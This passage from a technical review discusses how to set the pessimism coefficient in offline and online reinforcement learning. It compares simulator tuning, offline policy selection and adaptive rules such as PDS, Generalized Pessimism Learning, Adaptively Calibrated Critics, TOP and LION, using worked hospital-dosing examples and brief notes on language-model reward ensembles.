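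Simulator tuning is a reasonable way to find out what a method can achieve with good settings, but it doesn't show how well the method would work for someone who has to choose k without a simulator. It can also distort comparisons between methods, because a method with more settings to tune gains more from a long search. Ghasemipour and colleagues reduced this problem on the walking robots by allowing MSG and two rival methods twelve settings each.

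In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022) propose accounting for the evaluations used in tuning by reporting the expected best score at each evaluation budget, meaning the number of trained policies that someone can try in the real environment. These expected scores can be computed from the results of a finished search, without additional training. In tasks from robotics, finance and energy management, the preferred algorithm changed with the budget, and plain imitation of the recorded actions often did better when the budget was small.

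The table illustrates the calculation with An and colleagues' hopper scores, for someone who picks values of η at random from the five tested, tries each in the simulator and keeps the best. Imitation has no penalty to tune.

| Source of the data | Imitation | One value tried | Two values | Three values | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 3.7 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 18.6 | 25.3 |
| Partly trained policy | 54.1 | 76.2 | 97.8 | 101.3 | 102.2 |
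| Expert policy | 107.7 | 88.5 | 110.1 | 110.2 | 110.3 |

On the expert's data, imitation beats the ensemble when only one value is tried, because one of the five values fails completely. With two tries, the ensemble is slightly ahead. On the random policy's data, the score keeps rising until all five values have been tried, because only η = 0 does well. These budgets are somewhat too favourable, because each score is already an average over four seeds.

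The search also requires enough trial episodes to measure each policy's success rate accurately. If a policy reaches the goal half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is 5 percentage points with 100 episodes and 16 points with 10 episodes.

The problem has continued in newer work. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) finds that earlier methods often relied on extensive, undocumented online tuning. It proposes an evaluation protocol that states the online tuning budget. It also reimplements a range of algorithms in short, single-file programs, because differences in supporting code had made it hard to tell which part of a method produced its score.

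### What the recorded data can settle

Offline policy selection is meant to work without the simulator. A common method, fitted Q evaluation, trains a new critic for each finished policy while keeping the policy fixed. The critic's training target is the recorded reward plus its own discounted value for the policy's next action. The policy's score is the critic's average value at the start of an episode.

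Paine and colleagues (2020) tested offline selection on a large scale in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They found that offline algorithms were sensitive to their settings, and that the quality of the selection depended heavily on the learning algorithm and the method of estimating values. When they chose both carefully, they could rank the policies reliably and pick one close to the best in the set. Offline selection can therefore work, but a ranking method that works for one set of policies may fail for policies that depart further from the data.

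Suppose k = 1 gives a policy that prescribes the usual dose, which is worth 7, and k = 0.5 gives a policy that prescribes triple the dose. The training critics value the triple dose at 8, but its true value is 4. A new critic has no records of that dose either. If it extrapolates as the old ones did, it also values the dose at about 8, and the search selects k = 0.5. Subtracting a penalty from the new critic's values might prevent this, but someone would then have to choose that penalty's coefficient.

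Better estimation can't remove this limit. Two hospitals could have identical records, in which no physician ever gave the triple dose, even though the dose is worth 11 in one and 4 in the other. Any procedure that uses only the records must choose the same k for both, though the better policy differs. Further assumptions about how patients respond to higher doses could determine which policy is better, but the records provide no way to test those assumptions at doses no physician gave.

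The records are more informative about policies that stay close to what physicians did. If a policy agrees with the physicians' choice on 90% of days, independently from day to day, it agrees throughout a thirty-day stay about 4% of the time. Out of 50,000 such stays, roughly 2,100 show what happened when physicians acted exactly as the policy would. If the policy agrees on 70% of days, only about one stay matches it throughout. A lower k usually lets the policy depart further from the records, so there is least evidence about the least cautious policies. Even the matching stays can mislead if physicians acted on information missing from the records.

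The data can therefore rule out a k whose policy does badly on familiar actions, or whose predicted values are impossible. They can also help rank cautious policies that differ only where records are plentiful. When two values of k differ mainly in how far they let the policy depart from the data, choosing between them requires trials, a trustworthy simulator or outside knowledge. A hospital with a small budget for trials could start with the most cautious policy that improves on the physicians' estimated results, and lower k only after reviewing the outcomes.

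### Tuning against a gold model or human labels

The objection is weaker for reward models, because people can read a draft letter without sending it to a patient. Researchers can therefore generate answers under several values of k and have people or a gold model judge them.

For best-of-n selection, trying more values costs almost nothing:

1. Generate n answers to each prompt and store every member's score for each of them, centred for each prompt.
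2. Have the gold model score all the answers.
3. For each k, find the answer with the highest penalised score and look up its gold score.
4. Average these gold scores over the prompts and compare the values of k.

In best-of-n selection, trying a new k or λ takes only arithmetic once the scores are stored. Searching over λ in policy training takes far more compute, because each λ changes which answers the policy learns to write and so needs its own run. The best value from best-of-n selection is a sensible starting point for that search.

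Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training comparisons, choose λ, and evaluate the final answers. The search can therefore favour a λ that scores well because of the gold model's mistakes. A λ chosen this way is a candidate to check against human judgements on prompts not used in the search.

Human labels avoid the gold model's mistakes, but detecting small differences takes many labels. Suppose people compare answers chosen with some k to answers chosen with k = 0. If the true win rate is 57%, about 400 comparisons give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. If the true win rate is 53%, it takes about 2,200. Testing six values of k against 0 with 2,200 comparisons each would take about 13,000 in total. With best-of-n selection, neighbouring values of k often lead to the same answer, and people need to label only the prompts where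 the answers differ.

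## Rules that set the coefficient from data

Searching for k by hand requires training many policies and, usually, running many trials in a simulator. Some methods calculate the penalty from the data or adjust it during training. Provable Data Sharing (PDS) uses only recorded data, so it needs no new feedback, and neither does the formula that derives the variance weight from the KL coefficient. Generalized Pessimism Learning, Adaptively Calibrated Critics, and Tactical Optimism and Pessimism are for programs that keep acting in their environment. Other methods train one policy for a range of caution levels and leave the choice of level until the policy is in use.

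### A coefficient from the fall in mean reward

Suppose a second hospital shares its patients' readings and doses but never recorded a reward. Its records still show how patients respond to each dose, but a program can't learn from them until something fills in the missing rewards. A model trained on the first hospital's rewards may overrate treatments that the first hospital rarely used. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train ten models to predict rewards and lower the predictions where the models disagree. For each unlabelled step, PDS uses

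reward = lowest of the ten predictions − k·s,

or zero if the result is negative. Here s is the models' disagreement, calculated by dividing by N. The coefficient is

k = 25 · max(μ − μ̂, 0) / |μ|,

where μ is the mean reward on the labelled data and μ̂ is the mean predicted reward on the unlabelled data. A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero.

If the means are 0.8 and 0.6, the reward falls by a quarter and k is 6.25. The penalty is subtracted from the lowest prediction, which for ten Gaussian predictions is already about 1.67 measured standard deviations below the mean. A step with a mean prediction of 0.6 and a disagreement of 0.05 then gets a reward of about 0.20.

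Multiplying every reward by ten leaves k unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. If every reward is 10 points higher, the means are 10.8 and 10.6, and k drops to 0.46. The same step now gets 10.49, equivalent to 0.49 on the old scale, although neither the patients nor the models' disagreement has changed. If the labelled mean is close to zero, k can be very large. The rule therefore requires a reward with a meaningful zero, which reward models trained on comparisons don't have.

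Hu and colleagues justify the formula by observing that the pessimism a domain needs is proportional to the difference in mean reward. But the mean μ̂ is itself a prediction, so it may not fall at all if the models badly overrate the second hospital's treatments. In that case k is zero just when a large penalty is needed, and only the minimum remains as a safeguard.

Their theorem doesn't support the number 25 either. It doesn't use the formula for k. It covers linear models with the confidence radius discussed earlier, and it bounds the loss by two terms. One shrinks with more data of either kind, and the other only with more labelled data, because unlabelled records contain no information about rewards.

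### What PDS gained, and where it lost

Hu and colleagues passed the completed data to IQL and compared PDS with two simpler ways to fill in rewards. One sets every missing reward to zero, as PDS would with an infinite k. The other uses a model's predictions with no penalty. The table gives scores for the four robot tasks in which the labelled and unlabelled data differ most, and the average over all ten.

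| Robot, labelled data, unlabelled data | Zeros | Plain predictions | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert, random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Walker, expert, random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Hopper, random, expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker, random, expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |
| Average of ten tasks | 47.7 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 53.0 |

PDS beat both alternatives on eight of the ten tasks. It lost to zeros on the hopper task with expert labels and random unlabelled data, and to plain predictions on one walker task, by 79.9 to 79.1.

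On four tasks with a simulated robot arm, PDS averaged 119.1 and plain predictions averaged 105.5, though plain predictions were marginally better at opening a door. In AntMaze, PDS did worse on two of four groups of tasks than a method that selects which records to share by their estimated values and sets their missing rewards to zero. The larger of PDS's two losses was 29.2 to 37.2, and its biggest win was 53.2 to 33.3.

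In the last column of the table, plain predictions scored 95.3 on the walker task, far above the 15.8 for the true rewards, so these results reflect more than the accuracy of the rewards. The appendix also reports different PDS scores for the same tasks. For expert labels and random unlabelled data, it gives 61.5 on the hopper and 77.6 on the walker, where the table has 42.7 and 39.5. With the higher hopper score, PDS would have beaten zeros.

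In the appendix, ten models without the penalty scored 39.4 on that hopper task and 18.9 on that walker task, well below PDS, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gain. When the labels come from a random policy and the unlabelled data from an expert, k should be zero if the models predict higher rewards for the expert. Any gain from pessimism would then come from the minimum, not from the formula for k.

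Hu and colleagues used a constant of 25 in every experiment, across robots, mazes and a robot arm. This is some evidence that the constant carries over between simulated control tasks, but someone still had to choose it.

### Adjusting the penalty until the estimated bias disappears

In Generalized Pessimism Learning, Cetin and Celiktutan subtract a penalty of b times the average gap between pairs of critics, and they learn b during training. For independent Gaussian critics, this corresponds to a k of about 1.13b, measured in true standard deviations.

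The method estimates bias by comparing two kinds of prediction. The policy picks its next action for its high score, so the value of that action tends to be too high. An action from the stored data was not picked to exploit the critics' current errors, so Cetin and Celiktutan assume that its value is right on average. If the training targets are higher than the critics' values for the stored actions, the penalty is too small. The update is

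new b = old b + step size × average of (target − current value).

Suppose the five critics again value tomorrow's dose at 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11. Their mean is 8 and the average gap between pairs is 2.8. With b = 0.5, a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the target for today's dose is 1 + 0.9 × (8 − 0.5 × 2.8) = 6.94. If the critics currently value today's dose at 6, the target is 0.94 too high by this measure. A plain update with a step size of 0.1 raises b by 0.1 × 0.94, to 0.594. The target would equal 6 at a b of about 0.87. The actual method averages over many stored steps and uses an optimizer that rescales each update.

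The rule's weak point is its assumption about stored actions. Suppose today's dose is really worth 5, but the critics have learned to value it at 6.94. The target and the current value then match, so b doesn't change, although both are 1.94 too high. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that early bias can enter the critics this way. In their tests, the learned penalty still kept the measured bias much closer to zero than either no penalty or a fixed penalty equivalent to taking the lower of two critics' values.

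The formula doesn't use observed returns, so a program could apply it to a fixed dataset. But Cetin and Celiktutan tested it only on programs that kept collecting data, so new trials could correct the critics' mistakes. They leave offline learning to future work.

### How much a learned penalty helped

Cetin and Celiktutan added the rule to Soft Actor-Critic with ten critics and ran it on five simulated robots. After 100,000 steps, the modified agent averaged 0.81 of the score that ordinary Soft Actor-Critic reached after 3 million steps. On the same measure, REDQ averaged 0.48, and MBPO, which learns an ensemble of dynamics models, averaged 0.52.

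Part of that lead may come from a newer network design, so the tests with b held constant are more informative. These tests used the same networks on three of the robots, and the learned penalty did better than constant values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on all three. Cetin and Celiktutan then gave each robot its own constant, the average of the final values from its best runs.

| Robot | Best constant b found | Equivalent k, in true standard deviations |
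|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Humanoid | 0.86 | 0.97 |

By the end of training, these constants did almost as well as the learned penalty on the walker and the humanoid. The learned penalty was still the best overall, but on these two tasks, knowing the right constant in advance would give most of its advantage. The best constant for the humanoid was about 2.5 times the best constant for the walker, even with the same method and number of critics.

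The starting value of b still mattered. When b started far from its eventual range, it rarely settled during the experiments. The best starting value was 0.25 for the walker, 0.5 for the ant and 0.75 for the humanoid.

The method also improved learning from camera images. On twelve tasks, its average score after 3 million frames was 720, compared with 671 for the existing method, DrQv2. Cetin and Celiktutan raised the average to 744 by using a smaller b for the policy than for the critics early in training. The difference started at 0.5 and fell to zero over 500,000 steps. The smaller b encourages exploration, but it adds two numbers to choose, the starting difference and the number of steps over which it falls to zero.

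### Comparing predictions with observed returns

A program that acts in its environment has a more direct measure of bias, which is to wait until the episode ends and compare the critics' predictions with the total reward that followed. Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this comparison to control a setting c, where a higher c means less pessimism:

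new c = old c + 0.1 × average of (observed return − predicted value) / typical size of that difference.

The division makes the rule independent of the reward's units. If the predictions are too high, c falls, which lowers the next targets. The returns are unbiased but noisy, so Dorka and colleagues use them only to adjust c slowly, and the critics still train on their ordinary targets.

They applied the rule mainly to Truncated Quantile Critics (TQC), in which each of five critics predicts many possible returns instead of one average. TQC pools and sorts these values, then drops the highest 5d (d per critic) before computing the target. The adaptive version sets d = 5 − c and starts with c = 2.5. If the predictions average 450, the observed returns average 400, and the typical difference is 100, c falls by 0.05 and d rises from 2.50 to 2.55. The program rounds 5d to a whole number.

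TQC's predictions spread out because the ensemble members disagree and also because the outcomes themselves are random. Dropping the highest predictions therefore penalises aleatoric uncertainty as well as disagreement, so the penalty isn't a multiple of disagreement.

Dorka and colleagues also applied the rule to TD3, which is closer to adjusting k. Each of the two critics trains on c times its own value plus 1 − c times the lower value, with c between 0 and 1. Averaged over both critics, the value used in the target is

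mean − (1 − c) · s,

with division by N. The rule therefore adjusts k between 0 and 1, and improved TD3's performance. It can't make k larger than 1, however badly the critics overestimate.

With TQC on six simulated robots, no fixed d worked well on all of them. Dropping nothing did much worse on three robots, d = 2 did clearly worse on two, and d = 5 matched the adaptive rule on only two. The adaptive rule matched the best fixed value on each robot, with ten random seeds per setting, and had smaller value errors on average than the fixed settings. The d it chose changed during training and differed widely between robots, but was similar between runs on the same robot, so the differences between robots are unlikely to be due to chance.

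On twelve robot-arm tasks, the method reached a nearly perfect success rate after 2 million steps, well above the final rate of Soft Actor-Critic. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive rule, because the method also uses TQC, which itself differs from Soft Actor-Critic. Dorka and colleagues ran a more specific test by training the critics four times per step instead of once. With the extra training, the adaptive method improved on every robot, while TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic improved on some and got worse on others. More training lets bias build up faster, so a rule that detects bias should help most in this setting.

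Outside a simulator, getting this feedback requires treating many patients under the policy being trained. Each update uses a little over 5,000 recent decisions, or about 170 thirty-day patient stays, and the updates start only after 25,000 decisions, or about 830 stays. The hospital's old records can't replace these stays, because the records show how the physicians' policy performed.

The same c also applies to every state. If the critics' estimates are 2 points too low for nine patients in ten and 18 points too high for the tenth, the average bias is zero, so c does not change.

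### Choosing between settings by return

Removing the average bias may not produce the best policy, since a uniform bias does no harm and some optimism can help exploration. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead selects the penalty by how well the program performs. Its method, TOP, treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of the one it picked.

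TOP picks a penalty setting, runs an episode with it, and uses the change in return since the previous episode as feedback. A standard update for such a problem gives each setting a weight w and picks it with a probability p proportional to e^w. After an episode, only the chosen setting's weight changes:

new w = old w + step size × change in return / p.

Dividing by p makes up for the program picking some settings less often than others. If two settings each have a 50% probability, the step size is 0.1 and the improvement is 2 points, the chosen setting's weight rises by 0.4 and its probability rises to 60%.

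TOP can switch between optimism and pessimism during training. It outperformed methods with a fixed degree of optimism on a series of continuous control tasks, and set a new best result on tasks with images as input. *DROP* (2024), which combines optimism and pessimism in a different way, cites TOP and 2025 work by Nauman and Cygan among several efforts to get the advantages of both.

The feedback is noisy, since a return can rise because the policy was already improving or the episode happened to be easy. It can also be delayed, as a change in the critics' targets may take many episodes to affect the policy. The program gets only one return per episode, so it can compare only a few settings.

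Cetin and Celiktutan tested a version of TOP's rule inside their own method, with b = 0 and b = √2 as the two options. It matched their rule on the humanoid but did far worse on the walker and the ant. On three image tasks, it averaged 583 after 3 million frames, compared with 635 for their rule and 545 for DrQv2.

The bandit's two options partly explain this result. A b of √2 subtracts about 1.6 true standard deviations, much more than any of the best constants in the earlier table, and the bandit had no option between that and zero. Cetin and Celiktutan say that TOP's penalty levels were chosen after testing many settings on the same family of robot tasks. A bandit choosing among 0, 0.34, 0.53 and 0.86 might have done better, though it would have needed more episodes to tell them apart. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using two widely spaced options than against selecting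 by return.

### Learning many levels of caution at once

Most of this feedback is unavailable during offline training, but the policy must eventually be used on real patients. Some methods therefore train for a range of caution levels and choose the level only when the policy is in use.

Confidence-conditioned value functions give the critic a confidence level as an extra input, and the critic learns a score for each level that is meant to lie below the true value with that probability. In the example of the two doses, the usual dose has a mean of 7 and a disagreement of 0.2, and the triple dose has a mean of 8 and a disagreement of 2. If the disagreement were calibrated and Gaussian, their scores would be 6.7 and 4.7 at a confidence level of 95%, and 7 and 8 at 50%. The usual dose would score higher at any level above about 71%. The program can change the level as it observes how the patient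 responds, without retraining the critic.

Adaptive offline policies instead use each day's readings to update the weight on each ensemble member. Members that agree on the records may make different predictions about a new patient, and the readings show which was closer. Suppose two members start with equal weight, and the first gave today's readings a probability of 0.6 while the second gave them 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the weights become 75% and 25%. A policy that takes these weights as an input can start with cautious doses and raise the dose only if the members that predict a benefit from it keep predicting well. This works only if the members also make different predictions for the cautious doses. If they disagree only about the triple dose, readings at the usual dose won't change their weights.

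### A dial for the user

Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the choice to the person in charge of the system. Their method, LION, trains a policy that takes the patient's state and a dial setting x between 0 and 1. For each simulated step, training maximises

x · reward − (1 − x) · squared distance from the original action.

At x = 0 the policy imitates the people or program that produced the data, and at x = 1 it optimizes only the predicted reward. Suppose the physician's usual dose has a predicted reward of 0.5, while another dose has a predicted reward of 0.9 and a squared distance of 0.6. For this single step, the policy keeps the usual dose until x exceeds 0.6.

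The dial controls closeness to the original policy, not k. LION takes the lowest reward predicted by any dynamics model in its ensemble, but this pessimism is the same at every setting of the dial. At x = 1, taking that minimum is the only protection that remains.

Training draws a new x for each simulated episode. Swazinna and colleagues found that the policy needs the most training at the ends of the range, so they use a distribution in which about three quarters of the draws lie within 0.05 of one end or the other. They add a separate penalty that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions when x = 0.

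The tests of LION used 16 datasets from a simulated industrial control task. The data came from a good, a mediocre and a bad policy, mixed with different shares of random actions. At its best dial setting, LION matched or beat the best earlier method on 13 datasets and was close on the other three. This comparison again relies on knowing the best setting.

In a second test, which is closer to real use, a user starts at x = 0, raises x in steps of 0.05, and stops at the last setting before performance drops. Swazinna and colleagues compared this with an equivalent search over separately trained MOPO policies. That search started at a large penalty weight of 2.5 and lowered it in steps of 0.1. Returns closer to zero are better.

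| Policy behind the data | Final dial setting | LION's return | Final MOPO weight | MOPO's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, 40% random actions | 1.0 | −102.4 | 2.4 | −107.2 |
| Mediocre, no random actions | 0.2 | −70.8 | 2.4 | −87.8 |
| Good, 60% random actions | 0.35 | −58.9 | 2.5 | −72.4 |

The MOPO search stopped almost immediately each time. Separately trained policies behaved very differently even with nearly equal penalty weights, so a random drop in performance ended the search. The same irregularity could mislead a search over k that compares separately trained policies. LION's single network changes gradually with the dial, and its performance usually rose to one peak and then fell.

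One could build a similar dial for k by drawing a new k during training and giving it to the policy as an input. The critics would also need k as an input, because they predict the reward of following the policy, and the policy differs for each k. This may be difficult in practice, since Swazinna and colleagues could not make LION work with learned value functions. They use simulated episodes of 100 steps instead, which limits LION on tasks where the reward comes much later.

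A user also has to notice when performance drops. This may take minutes in a factory with frequent measurements, but a hospital would need many patient stays at each setting, and a rare serious harm might not appear in any of them. Starting from imitation makes the first steps safer if the imitation is accurate.

### The numbers that someone still has to choose

Each rule replaces k, or a similar setting, with other constants. The hope is that these vary less between tasks than k does.

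| Rule | Feedback it uses | Constants that remain | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDS | Recorded data only | The factor of 25 and the zero point of the reward | Walking robots, AntMaze, robot arm |
| Generalized Pessimism Learning | Stored steps from a program that keeps acting | Starting value and step size for b | Five simulated robots, twelve image tasks |
| Adaptively Calibrated Critics | Returns of recent episodes | Range of c, step size, and how often to update | Six simulated robots, twelve robot-arm tasks |
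| TOP | Change in return between episodes | The list of settings and the bandit's step size | Simulated control tasks, some with images |
| LION | A user's observations after training | Size of each dial step and when to stop | Sixteen industrial control datasets |

Dorka and colleagues provide the best evidence that such constants can be reused. They used the same settings on all 18 tasks except for how often they updated c, which they adjusted to the episode length. Several values of the step size worked about equally well. The upper limit of 5 for d is less independent of tuning, because it was the largest value TQC needed when it was tuned for each robot.

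None of these five methods was tested on reward models for language models. For these models, human labels on the policy's own answers could replace observed returns. Suppose the penalised reward model scores the trained policy's answers 2.0 points above the starting model's, while a gold model on the same scale scores them only 1.2 points above. The reward model then overstates the improvement by 0.8 points, and a rule like that of Dorka and colleagues would raise k. If all the ensemble members share the same errors, however, raising k would do little to correct the overstatement and the rule could keep raising it, so k would need an upper limit.
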